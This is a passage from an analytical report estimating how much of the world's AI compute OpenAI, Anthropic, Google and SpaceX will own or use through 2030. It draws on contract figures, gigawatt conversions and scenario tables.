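OpenAI has announced that it reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. That capacity is under contract, but most of it is not yet running. After the November elections, OpenAI's executives discussed whether to revise their expectations for 2027 but had not decided on any cuts, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The company's largest announced site, in Ohio, would reach about 8 gigawatts in stages through 2032. OpenAI intends to own some of its future campuses, so the share of AI compute it owns could rise from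 almost nothing to a few percent by 2030.

### Anthropic

News reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at $518 billion to about $800 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described a confidential draft of the prospectus in September 2026. Tom's Hardware got the higher figure by adding up the deals in the public version from October, which included new contracts and larger amounts for some old ones.

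| Supplier | September draft | October prospectus | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion | 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
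| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | Only for breach or late delivery |
| Nscale | not included | up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | not included | $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | over $20 billion | over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |
| More TPUs, from Google and others | not included | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
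| Total | $518 billion | $782–807 billion | | |

About half of the difference comes from the additional TPUs for 2028–2031. Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, account for another $86 billion. Anthropic said that about 80% of the $518 billion either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. Only about $480 billion of the larger total, or 60%, clearly meets either condition (own calculation). The rest includes the SpaceX contracts, the estimate for future TPUs, and most of the Lambda deal, which either side can end if Lambda fails to secure a site.

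Since these payments run over as many as ten years, the totals can't be compared directly with one year of world spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. The contracts charge very different prices, so we convert them to capacity separately (own calculations):

| Contracts | Payment | Assumed price | Capacity |
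|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion in total | $35 billion of equipment per GW | 4.6 GW |
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $34 billion a year | $9–12.6 billion a year per GW | 2.7–3.7 GW |
| SpaceX | $37 billion a year | $30–50 billion a year per GW | 0.7–1.2 GW |
| Nscale and Lambda | about $13 billion a year | $12 billion a year per GW | 1.1 GW |
| Total | | | 9–11 GW |

The Broadcom price comes from the first financing round, which raised $35 billion for one gigawatt of TPUs. SpaceX would receive more than a third of the $103 billion a year but supply only about a tenth of the capacity. If Anthropic cancelled its SpaceX contract and rented elsewhere at ordinary prices, it would get about three times as much compute for the same money, though not as soon.

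If all 10 gigawatts were running at the end of 2027, with chips as efficient as the TPUv7, Anthropic would have about 14 million H100e. That would be 23% of the world total in the slow scenario, 18% in the middle one and 12% in the fast one (own calculations). However, deliveries could easily take until 2028.

Other estimates for Anthropic are much higher. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects it to have over 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. This figure counts announced capacity as well as the capacity covered by minimum payments. For example, Anthropic has announced up to 5 gigawatts of additional capacity from Amazon, according to The Decoder, but its minimum payments to Amazon would rent only about 1 gigawatt. Adding the future TPUs to the contracts in the table gives about 14 gigawatts by 2031. In the middle scenario, Anthropic's share in 2030 could be as low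 as 5% if it takes only what it has contracted, or as high as 18% if it reaches 30 gigawatts (own calculations). Its share depends more on whether customers keep buying enough Claude to justify the extra capacity than on any single contract.

The share of the world's compute that Anthropic owns depends on who counts as the owner of its leased TPUs. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt that financed the first of them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could own up to 5% of the world's compute in 2030 if we count such chips as its own, but almost none if we count them as the investors'.

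### Google

Google starts with the most compute, a quarter of the world total by ownership, and can buy its own chips cheaply. It plans to spend about $200 billion on capex in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects Google and Amazon to spend $300–500 billion each in 2027. That could bring Google close to the $460 billion that might have bought it half of the world's new compute. But if Amazon and SpaceX also spent that much, the world total would grow faster, and half of the new compute would cost more.

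Google is also working around slow grid connections. It is installing 930 megawatts of gas turbines at a campus in Armstrong County and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming, according to SemiAnalysis. Together, the turbines and fuel cells could supply less than a fifth of what SpaceX hopes to add in 2027.

We estimate that Google gets about 27% of the world's new AI compute. TPUs made up about 25% of sales in the third quarter of 2026, and Google probably keeps most of them. Its purchases from Nvidia add about 6 percentage points. At this rate, its share would stay near a quarter in all three scenarios.

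The most important assumption is how many TPUs Google keeps. 22V Research reports that Anthropic wants 5 gigawatts from Broadcom in 2027 and 10 in 2028. The 5 gigawatts alone would be about 7 million H100e, almost as much as Broadcom would ship to all TPU customers in a year at its latest quarterly rate (own calculation). If Broadcom cannot expand production fast enough, Google will have to choose between supplying its own fleet and selling TPUs to a competitor.

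About half of Google's machine-learning compute already goes to its cloud business, and Google cannot easily reclaim what it has promised to Anthropic until 2033. It is also renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, which suggests that even the largest owner is short of compute. If DeepMind keeps its estimated 46% of Google's chips, it will use about 12% of the world total.

### The four companies in 2030

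The table below uses each company's plan to estimate its share of the compute added worldwide from 2027 to 2030 in the middle scenario, and applies the same share to the other two. This is more realistic than fixing the planned gigawatts, since companies would cut their plans in a crash and expand them in a boom. In the table, SpaceX adds 10 gigawatts a year, rents out half of its compute and improves its compute per gigawatt by 34% a year, while OpenAI follows its $856 billion budget. The lower figures for Anthropic's use include only the deals in its prospectus, and the higher ones assume 30 gigawatts. For Google, use means compute used by DeepMind.

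SpaceX's figures depend on the most optimistic assumption. If it reached only 8 gigawatts in 2028 and added 3 a year after that, it would own about 8% of the world total in the middle scenario instead of 27%. All figures are this reference's own calculations. Rows for owned and used compute overlap, so adding them together would count some compute twice.

| Company | Measure | End of 2026 | Share of new compute, 2027–2030 | Slow, 2030 | Middle, 2030 | Fast, 2030 |
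|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Owned | 7% | 28% | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| SpaceX | Used | 4% | 14% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| OpenAI | Owned | near 0 | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| OpenAI | Used | 17% | 14% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic | Owned | near 0 | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Anthropic | Used | 9% | 5–19% | 6–16% | 5–18% | 5–19% |
| Google | Owned | 25% | 27% | 26% | 27% | 27% |
| Google | Used (DeepMind) | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
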